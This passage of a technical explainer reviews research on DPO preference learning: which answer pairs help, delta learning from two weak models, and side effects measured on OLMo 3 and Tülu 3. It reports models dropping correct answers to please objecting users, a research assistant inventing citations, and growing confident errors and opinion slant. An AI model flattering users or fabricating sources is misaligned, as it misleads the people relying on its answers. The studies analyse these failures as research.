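Here $\bar h$ is the DPO score without the factor $\beta$, averaged over the answer's tokens so that length alone does not increase it. The second term is the SFT loss on the chosen answer, also averaged over tokens. Its weight $\alpha_c$ depends on the dataset $c$. The weight is large where an answer must state particular facts or follow a strict format, and small or zero where many answers would do, as with style or refusing malicious requests.

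The SFT term also prevents a known failure of DPO, in which the chosen answer becomes less likely while the rejected one's probability falls even faster. In the earlier example with three possible answers, DPO's loss was the same for a policy that always gave the chosen answer and one that gave it 20% of the time. Without the averaging over tokens, an SFT term with a weight of 0.1 would add nothing to the first policy's loss and 0.16 to the second's. Yu and colleagues, who trained models to answer questions about images, describe a similar combined loss.

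This conflicts less with the budget study than it seems to. Raghavendra and colleagues started from pretrained models that had never learned to answer in the required form. The Thomson developers started from Qwen models that had already been instruction-tuned, so they skipped only a further round of SFT. They also included some instruction-style data in an extra stage of pretraining. Neither project shows that DPO works well on a model that has seen no example answers.

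Some disagreement remains over whether additional SFT is safe. In the budget study, SFT steadily improved its target task, while the Thomson developers were concerned with the model's other abilities. Both can be right, since a model may get better at maths while forgetting other things. DPO also had mixed effects. After the first DPO stage, Thomson's scores rose by 9.1% for multilingual tasks and 5.1% for reasoning, but fell by 2.9% for coding and 3.3% for writing.

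### Better chosen answers or a wider gap?

Once a model is ready for preference learning, the developer has to decide which answers to pair. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, tested this on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a public 8-billion-parameter model that had been through SFT but not preference learning. They collected five answers to each of about 42,000 UltraFeedback prompts and had a reward model sort them from best to worst. They then ran DPO on different combinations:

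| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | AlpacaEval 2 (win rate, adjusted for length) | MMLU (knowledge test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | 12.7% | 62.1% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% | 61.4% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% | 62.1% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% | 63.7% |
| Best | Worst | 36.5% | 64.8% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% | 63.4% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% | 63.3% |
| Best | High | 33.6% | 62.5% |

On the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, improving the chosen answer from low to best quality added 10.7 points, while making the rejected answer worse added at most 2.9. On MMLU the gains were much closer, at 3.4 and 2.3 points. Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen answer dominates, which is fair for AlpacaEval 2 but overstated for MMLU.

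A better chosen answer also widens the gap to the rejected one, so another experiment tested the two effects separately. Better chosen answers added 7.1 and 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 when the gap was held roughly constant, while a wider gap added only 0.8 and 1.4 points when the chosen answers were identical.

Much of the gain on AlpacaEval 2 did not require comparisons. Further SFT on the best answers alone reached 35.8%, almost as high as DPO on the best and worst answers. But SFT slightly lowered scores on MMLU and a test of instruction following, while DPO raised both by about three points.

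Pan and colleagues also tried pairing each best answer with one the current model had just written. The results were close to those of SFT, as Pan and colleagues had predicted mathematically and as Swamy and colleagues' proof about SPIN would suggest.

### Learning from two weak models

If chosen answers set the limit, a developer needs a source of answers better than the model's own. Pan and colleagues argue that it is unreasonable to expect a model trained with DPO to write much better answers than the chosen ones. Their own formula for the policy that minimises the DPO loss shows how it could:

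$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions that the chosen and rejected answers come from, and the formula assumes the two answers in a pair are drawn independently. If the rejected answers come from the reference model and $\beta$ is 1, the best policy is exactly $\pi_w$, so the chosen answers limit how good the policy can be.

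Now suppose a model answers correctly 50% of the time, and only 30% of the chosen answers and 10% of the rejected ones are correct. Correct answers are three times as common among the chosen answers as among the rejected ones, and wrong answers are slightly less common. At $\beta=1$ the best policy is correct 79% of the time. SFT on the same chosen answers would lower the model's accuracy towards 30%.

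Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, propose that real models can learn from such a difference. They first tested this by counting the bold headings in a model's answers. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct averaged 5.9 headings per answer before further training and 4.4 after SFT on answers with three headings. After DPO with three-heading answers preferred over two-heading ones, it averaged 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preference labels cut the average to 1.1, and pairing answers that both had three headings left it almost unchanged.

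The researchers then applied the method to Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the same starting model that Pan and colleagues used. For each prompt, one small model wrote the chosen answer and an even smaller model from the same family wrote the rejected one. No person or AI judge compared the answers. The baseline was Tülu 3's original preference data, for which much larger models had written the answers and GPT-4o had scored them for about $10,000.

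| Preference data | Average score of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Tülu's average score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | Several models, many much larger | 63.0 |

The larger Qwen model's answer was not always better, but labeling it as the better one agreed with GPT-4o's judgment on 80.5% of pairs. Using GPT-4o's labels instead gave an average of 62.9 across the 11 benchmarks, so the cheaper labels did not hurt performance.

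The best result is weaker evidence that a model can learn from answers worse than its own than the average scores suggest. Qwen 2.5 3B was about as good as Tülu overall, but it scored 63.1 on the MATH benchmark, compared with Tülu's 31.2. Tülu's rise to 42.6 could therefore come partly from imitating a model that was better at math. The smaller Qwen pair provides a cleaner test on GSM8K, because the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 66.2, well below Tülu's 76.0, and Tülu still improved to 79.8.

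Another clean test found a much smaller gain. Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of the 3-billion-parameter version, so no chosen answer was better than what it could already write. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on its own answers lowered the score to 62.7, and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2.

### Why the difference can be enough

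Geng and colleagues also prove that delta learning can work for a much simpler model, a classifier that separates two groups of points with a straight boundary. Training moves the student classifier towards the better of two teachers and away from the worse one. Mistakes that both teachers make largely cancel out. The rest of the update moves the student partly towards the correct boundary and partly towards errors that the teachers do not share. In a problem with many dimensions, these errors are unlikely to line up with the student's own, so most pairs of teachers help.

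The useful part of this push is proportional to

$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)\,(1-\alpha_0^2)$$

where $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_0$ measure how closely the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student match the correct boundary, with 1 meaning a perfect match. If the student improves from 0.5 to 0.9, the second factor falls from 0.75 to 0.19, so the same two teachers help a strong student much less. Training also has to stop in time, because the student eventually starts to learn the teachers' errors.

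In language models, the quality gap between the paired answers and the quality of the answers themselves both mattered. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models and had GPT-4o rate a sample of each model's answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the gap between the two models' ratings grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers, which were much worse than Tülu's, helped less than expected from the gap.

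Two pairings made Tülu worse. In both, the chosen answers came from the strongest model, Qwen 2.5 72B, and the rejected ones came from the 32B or the 14B version. During training, the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected answers fell. Geng and colleagues suspect that Tülu was learning to avoid good answers, because even the rejected ones were much better than its own.

Pan and colleagues emphasise the quality of the chosen answer, while Geng and colleagues emphasise the gap in quality between the chosen and rejected answers. Both started from the same model, so they probably differ mainly because they measured success differently. The advantage of better chosen answers was largest on AlpacaEval 2, which is only one of Geng and colleagues' 11 benchmarks. Their results also agree more than their conclusions suggest. In Pan and colleagues' study, training on low-quality chosen answers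 still doubled the AlpacaEval 2 win rate, and Geng and colleagues found that very weak chosen answers limited the gain.

Delta learning needs no rater for the new pairs, but the chosen answers must differ from the rejected ones in a way we want the model to learn. The experiment with headings shows how much DPO can amplify a consistent difference between chosen and rejected answers. If the larger model also flatters users more, training can amplify the flattery too.

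### How much should come from the model itself?

On-policy answers contain the model's own mistakes, but they help only if someone labels those mistakes well. Pan and colleagues replaced 10% or 20% of their data with pairs whose rejected answers came from the model being trained. This raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 34.5% to about 39% when the chosen answers were good, but only from 25.8% to between 27% and 28% when they were poor. They did not test larger shares, citing earlier reports that too much on-policy data can make training unstable.

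In the image experiments by Yu and colleagues, on-policy pairs helped only when they came from rubric scores, and those pairs also had to meet strict rules. The chosen answer had to meet nearly all the essential criteria, and the rejected one had to fail at least one of them or fall partly short on two. The two answers' total scores had to differ by a minimum amount, and no answer could appear more than twice.

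The Thomson developers used preference pairs to correct particular faults. Their research assistant sometimes answered without searching and invented its citations. To correct this, they had several models continue from the same point in a task, then paired a continuation that searched first with one that answered immediately. For summaries of retrieved documents, they paired the most and least accurate versions and discarded pairs whose accuracy scores differed by less than 0.10, because a gap that small could be the judge's error.

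They also had to decide how much of each kind of data to include. An automated search found a mixture that beat the one they had chosen by hand. But the best mixture for their smaller model would have done worse than the hand-chosen one on the larger model, so a mixture of preference data may not transfer even between two models in the same project.

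## What side effects does preference learning have, and is it still used?

Developers still use preference learning, often after supervised fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Researchers who tested models after each stage found that preference learning can make a model quicker to abandon a correct answer, more certain of wrong answers and more one-sided in its opinions. The other stages also contribute to some of these effects.

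### Where the stage sits in current pipelines

Tülu 3 (2024) and OLMo 3 (2025), two families of models from the Allen Institute for AI, have the best-documented training pipelines. The institute released the training data and a copy of each model after every stage. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes both pipelines as SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

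For Tülu 3's preference pairs, a GPT model judged answers from several models, including the one being trained. OLMo 3 uses about 260,000 pairs, most of them in two sets of 125,000 that no human rater labelled. In the first set, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answer and the far smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one, a method called delta learning. In the second, GPT-4.1 picked the chosen and rejected answers from those written by a pool of 23 open models. The remaining 10,000 pairs are multi-turn conversations.

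Other developers arrange training differently. Thomson's developers, for example, left out the separate SFT stage. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) outlines a pipeline for a web-browsing agent that runs SFT, then DPO on guardrail verdicts, then reinforcement learning.

Much less is public about the largest commercial models, including how much preference data their developers use and how heavily they weight it. Many open-weight developers release only a pretrained model and a finished one, so researchers can measure the total effect of training after pretraining but not the effect of each stage. This is why Blank and colleagues limited their study of training stages to OLMo and Tülu.

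### Giving in to a bare objection

Sycophancy can come from human raters who reward agreement, but OLMo 3 became more sycophantic during a stage that relied almost entirely on AI-written and AI-labelled pairs. Blank and colleagues asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study could answer, then objected to each correct answer. Eleven of the objections, such as "Are you sure?" and "That's wrong! Try again.", suggested no alternative. Six others, covered in an appendix, named a wrong option. The sycophantic agreement rate is the share of correct answers that the model changed to wrong ones after an objection.

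| Model | After an objection with no alternative | After an objection naming a wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B after SFT | 12.5% | 97.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B after DPO | 31.6% | 96.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B after verifiable rewards | 33.0% | 94.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | 11.4% | 71.4% |
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | 7.0% | 61.2% |
| Tülu 3 8B after verifiable rewards | 5.3% | 65.7% |
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT, then DPO on OLMo 3's pairs | 28.6% | 60.8% |

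The study's main result is in the middle column. OLMo's rate more than doubled during DPO and stayed there through the last stage. Tülu's own DPO stage lowered the rate, but the rate more than doubled when Blank and colleagues trained the same Tülu model on OLMo's pairs. The rate therefore depends more on the data than on the use of DPO.

The results in the right-hand column limit the claim. When the user named a wrong answer, the SFT version of OLMo already gave in almost every time, so DPO had little room to raise the rate. The Tülu model trained on OLMo's pairs gave in 60.8% of the time, down from 71.4% after SFT. Blank and colleagues nevertheless write that the six extra objections do not affect their findings, because the models keep mostly the same order. DPO made the models more likely to drop an answer after a bare objection, which is narrower than sycophancy in general.

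The test also forced the model to reply with a single letter, so it could not defend its answer or ask the user for a reason. The rates are useful for comparing stages, but they don't estimate how often a chatbot would give in during an ordinary conversation.

### How neutral-looking pairs can pass on a habit

To find out which pairs were responsible, Blank and colleagues trained the SFT version of OLMo on each large set separately. The pairs judged by GPT-4.1 raised the rate to 21.1%, and the delta-learning pairs raised it to 38.1% (the paper's text gives 35%). Reversing the labels on the delta-learning pairs cut the rate to 0.6%.

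Their explanation starts with the two models that wrote the answers. On the same test, Qwen3-32B gave in 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B only 0.6%. Neither rate is anywhere near 38.1%, so OLMo was not simply imitating its teachers. DPO, though, learns from the ratio between the chosen and the rejected distributions, as in the formula for learning from two weak models. If that formula applied directly to giving in, with $\beta=1$ for illustration and OLMo starting at 12.5%, the best policy would give in

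$$\frac{0.125\times\frac{13.6}{0.6}}{0.125\times\frac{13.6}{0.6}+0.875\times\frac{86.4}{99.4}}=79\%$$

of the time, far more than either teacher. With the labels reversed, the figure is 0.5%. This is not a forecast, because the training pairs contain no exchanges of this kind. It shows why a student can end up well outside the range of its two teachers, much as in the earlier experiment with bold headings.

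Blank and colleagues looked for a more obvious cause in the data and did not find one. Only 4% of the examples have several turns. The user corrects a fact in 11 of those, and the model doesn't abandon a correct answer in any of them. They also had an AI judge check whether each answer endorsed the user's stated view. Chosen answers did so 5.9% of the time and rejected ones 6.4%. When exactly one of the two answers endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen answer only 10.6% of the time. If anything, these pairs should have taught OLMo to disagree with users who are wrong.

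Removing the worst examples didn't help either. The researchers used a method that compares a model's internal activations before and after DPO to find the pairs that push it in a given direction. In earlier work, removing the top 30,000 pairs eliminated 63% of a different unwanted behaviour. Here, removing as many as 60,000 had little effect. Training on random subsets suggests why:

| Delta-learning pairs used | Rate after an objection with no alternative |
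|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |
| 125,000 | 38.1% |

Training on a random 75,000 of these pairs brings the rate to about the same level as the full DPO stage did. The influence seems to be spread thinly over the whole set, so a filter that removes a minority of the pairs leaves much of that influence in place.

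Other methods share this problem with DPO. Blank and colleagues tried six other ways of training on chosen and rejected answers, including KTO, IPO and SimPO, and got rates between 32% and 45%. The 45% figure is unreliable because almost half of that model's second replies contained no readable letter. SFT on the chosen answers alone raised the rate to 21.3%, an increase a little under half as large as DPO's. The contrast with rejected answers therefore accounts for much of the effect, but imitating the chosen answers also contributes.

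The weakest part of the explanation is the claim that the teachers' own sycophancy is what passes to the student. Blank and colleagues trained OLMo on many pairs of teachers and found that the logarithm of the ratio of the teachers' rates explained 76% of the variation in the student's rate. But a larger teacher usually differs from a smaller one in many ways at once. Two families of teachers help to separate the explanations:

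| Chosen answers from | Rejected answers from | Teachers' own rates | OLMo's rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-4B | 5.3% and 6.7% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | 6.7% and 5.3% | 6.6% |
| OLMo 2 32B | OLMo 2 7B | 27.1% and 46.4% | 11.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 32B | 46.4% and 27.1% | 17.9% |

The student followed the more sycophantic of the OLMo 2 teachers, as the explanation predicts, even though that model was smaller. With the Qwen teachers, it followed the larger model, which was slightly less sycophantic. The teachers' rates correctly predict whether OLMo's rate rose or fell in 14 of the paper's 16 single-teacher pairings, but predictions based only on which teacher was larger are also correct in 14.

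The experiments with reversed labels have another weakness. Training OLMo to prefer Qwen3-0.6B's responses over Qwen3-32B's lowered its accuracy on the full question set from 56% to 39%, so the training changed more than how OLMo reacts to objections.

Blank and colleagues suggest choosing teachers with similar rates, or having a judge pick answers from a large pool, as Tülu 3's developers did. Using a pool only partly solves the problem, since OLMo's GPT-judged pairs still raised the rate by almost nine points.

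### Wrong answers with more certainty

A wrong answer does less damage when the model gives it a low probability, because software can then flag it for checking. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, counted wrong answers that came with a high probability. For an answer of $T$ tokens, their measure of confidence is the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

$$\bar p=\exp\left(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right)$$

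An answer counted as confident if $\bar p$ was at least 0.95. This doesn't measure tone, because a model can phrase an answer cautiously and still give that exact wording a high probability.

They put 22,267 factual questions to four versions of Tülu 3 8B, starting with the pretrained Llama model underneath it. The fourth column follows from the two before it:

| Version | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong | Entropy of the first token |
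|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 6.5% | 0.28% | 4% | 3.63 |
| After SFT | 13.3% | 1.16% | 8% | 2.82 |
| After DPO | 21.3% | 2.79% | 12% | 2.15 |
| After verifiable rewards | 24.6% | 3.83% | 13% | 1.94 |

Every stage added confident errors. SFT quadrupled them, and DPO added the most, raising the count from 258 to 621. Much of the increase comes from the model becoming more confident about everything, including what it gets right. But the share of confident answers that were wrong also rose, from 1 in 24 to about 1 in 7.

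Tülu is a fair test because its answers stayed about three tokens long. The measure is much harder to interpret when answer length changes. In a second series of models, based on Mistral 7B, confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after SFT, then rose to 655 after DPO. The SFT model had started answering in sentences of 10 to 13 tokens, and ordinary words such as "the" or "official" have plausible alternatives that lower the average. With a threshold of 0.80, the SFT model had more confident errors than the pretrained one. The fifty-fold increase after DPO is therefore partly an artefact of the choice of threshold.

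The paper's headline claim, that post-training multiplies confident errors by 10 to 35, needs more caution. The paper compares pretrained models with finished ones from five families. Confident errors consistently rise, but the multiples are not dependable because the paper's tables disagree with one another. For Qwen3-8B, one table shows these errors rising from 50 to 1,768, and another shows them rising from 92 to 924. For Mistral 7B, one table shows accuracy falling after post-training, and another shows it rising on both sets of questions.

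Huang and colleagues fault the DPO loss for always pushing the model to widen the gap $m$ between the two implied scores. The push is proportional to $\sigma(-m)$, which is always above zero, so training can keep lowering the loss by making the model more certain, even when it hasn't learned the relevant fact. This is correct but incomplete, because $\sigma(-m)$ shrinks quickly, from 0.5 at a gap of zero to 0.05 at a gap of 3 and 0.002 at a gap of 6. Where raters disagree about similar pairs, the gap that minimizes the loss is also finite.

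Their own experiment suggests that the effect takes many passes over the data. A Mistral model made 1,615 confident errors before DPO, 1,630 after one pass and 2,409 after eight. Capping the gap, with a lower cap where the starting model was less certain, kept the eight-pass count to 1,559 but made almost no difference after one pass. OLMo 3's developers make only one pass. Tülu's much larger rise during its DPO stage must have had another cause, perhaps the size of its preference dataset or the content of its pairs.

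### Less variety

The last column of the Tülu table gives entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible first tokens. A model that chose evenly among 38 tokens would have an entropy of 3.63. The equivalent number of tokens is 17 after SFT, 9 after DPO and 7 after verifiable rewards.

Narrowing the range of answers helps with a factual question if the model settles on the right answer, but it would hurt someone who asks for ten story ideas and gets ten versions of one. Huang and colleagues didn't test creative requests, so their figures are only indirect evidence about variety in creative work. The formula for the best policy gives a reason to expect a loss of variety, since a small $\beta$ concentrates probability on the highest-scoring answer.

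Other kinds of training also lower entropy. SFT lowered the entropy more than DPO did. In a book about training with verifiable rewards on small budgets, Verma describes a search agent whose entropy collapsed at step 30.

### One-sided opinions

A model can also lose variety by favouring one side of a disputed question. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took American survey questions on which two groups' majority answers differed, such as Democrats and Republicans, or people with more and less education. They then built training sets that varied the share of examples in which one group's answer was correct, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. The other group's answer was correct in the rest.

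They trained three pretrained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with SFT, DPO and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to a prompt, eight here, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They tried five sequences. In the main comparison, they used the lopsided data only in the last stage and an even mixture in every earlier stage.

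Amplification is how far the model's share of answers for the larger side exceeds that side's share of the training data. If 70% of the examples follow one group and the model sides with that group 85% of the time, amplification is 15 points. The most a sequence could average over the mixtures tested is 25. The table gives averages over the three models and three pairs of groups:

| Sequence | Amplification on questions covered in training | Amplification on new questions |
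|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, DPO | 16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, GRPO | 8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 12.9 | −8.8 |

Every sequence exaggerated the majority on questions that were reworded versions of those in the training data. On new questions, the models still moved towards the majority, but by less than expected from the data.

Part of the amplification comes from the scoring. Liu and colleagues recorded only the model's most probable answer, so a model that had learned a 70–30 split perfectly would be recorded as giving the 70% answer every time and would appear to have exaggerated the split. They repeated the analysis with full probabilities and still found amplification, although they note that the order of the sequences may change.

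The DPO loss would produce amplification anyway. If a model starts evenly split between two answers and 70% of labels favour one, then at the loss's optimum the model should favour that answer by odds of $(0.7/0.3)^{1/\beta}$. The researchers set $\beta$ to 0.1, which makes the odds about 4,800 to 1. The optimum for SFT on the same examples is a 70–30 split.

GRPO had no penalty for moving away from the reference model in this study, so its expected reward is also highest when the model always sides with the majority. It amplified less because it ran out of training signal. All eight sampled answers are scored against the same target, so if they are all the same, none scores above average and the model doesn't change. DPO leaves the model confident, so the answers sampled in a later GRPO stage differ little. Liu and colleagues suggest this may be why SFT, DPO and then GRPO amplified least.

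The same mechanics make an existing slant hard to remove. Liu and colleagues used SFT to give Llama models a range of political leanings, then tried to bring them back to the middle. More SFT on a roughly even mixture worked from any starting point. DPO on an even mixture left a slanted model close to where it was, because evenly split labels only train the policy to match its reference model, which has the same slant. DPO needed a clear majority of opposing labels to restore balance. Some models that went through GRPO did not return to the middle with any mixture.

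When models wrote out their reasoning before answering, amplification mostly disappeared, though they still learned the majority's opinions. This is encouraging for current reasoning models, but the reasoning in the SFT and DPO data was written to support an answer chosen in advance.

Liu and colleagues found something similar to the OLMo result. They had Llama models with political, educational or religious leanings answer 5,000 questions each from tests of mathematics, general knowledge and common sense, then fine-tuned smaller models on those answers. The smaller models picked up their teachers' leanings, even though the data contained no opinion questions. In both studies, someone reading the training data would have had no reason to object to it.

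### Do models still need this stage?

The case for dropping preference learning is strongest where a program can check the result, as in DeepSeek's R1 work on reasoning. Many agent tasks also have a checkable outcome, such as whether a search found the right document. For this reason, Verma leaves preference tuning almost entirely aside, describing it as the stage that teaches taste and saying that verifiable rewards teach judgement. If preference learning contributes to sycophancy and slanted opinions, skipping it also removes one source of both.

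Defenders of preference learning can reply that many users notice taste, which automatic checks don't cover. Rubrics and AI judges can score taste, but training on the resulting comparisons is still preference learning. Even Verma's web agent has a DPO stage.

Some of this dispute comes from confusing the decline of human raters with the decline of preference learning. Many pipelines are dropping human raters faster than they are dropping preference learning. OLMo 3, for example, has a preference stage with a quarter of a million pairs that no person compared. A report that developers have stopped collecting human preferences and a report that they still run DPO may therefore describe the same model.

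The evidence that the stage helps is also incomplete. In the delta-learning experiments, DPO raised Tülu's average benchmark score by about six points, but the model was scored before the final stage, so we can't tell how much of that gain training on verifiable rewards would have produced without DPO. A direct test would train two copies of a model, one with DPO and one without, keep the rest of the pipeline the same, and have people compare the finished models on open-ended requests and safety. The stage-by-stage studies of OLMo and Tülu come close, but they always include DPO. They do show that DPO's effects can outlast later training, since OLMo's higher rate of giving in persisted.

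Preference learning still interests researchers because of both its benefits and its unknowns. A university group can now build a preference dataset by running two open models, with no raters to pay, and measure a gain within a single training run. But the group can't yet predict what else the model will learn by reading the pairs. Blank and colleagues had the complete dataset, the models that wrote it, and copies of the student from before and after training, but still could not find a small set of examples to remove.
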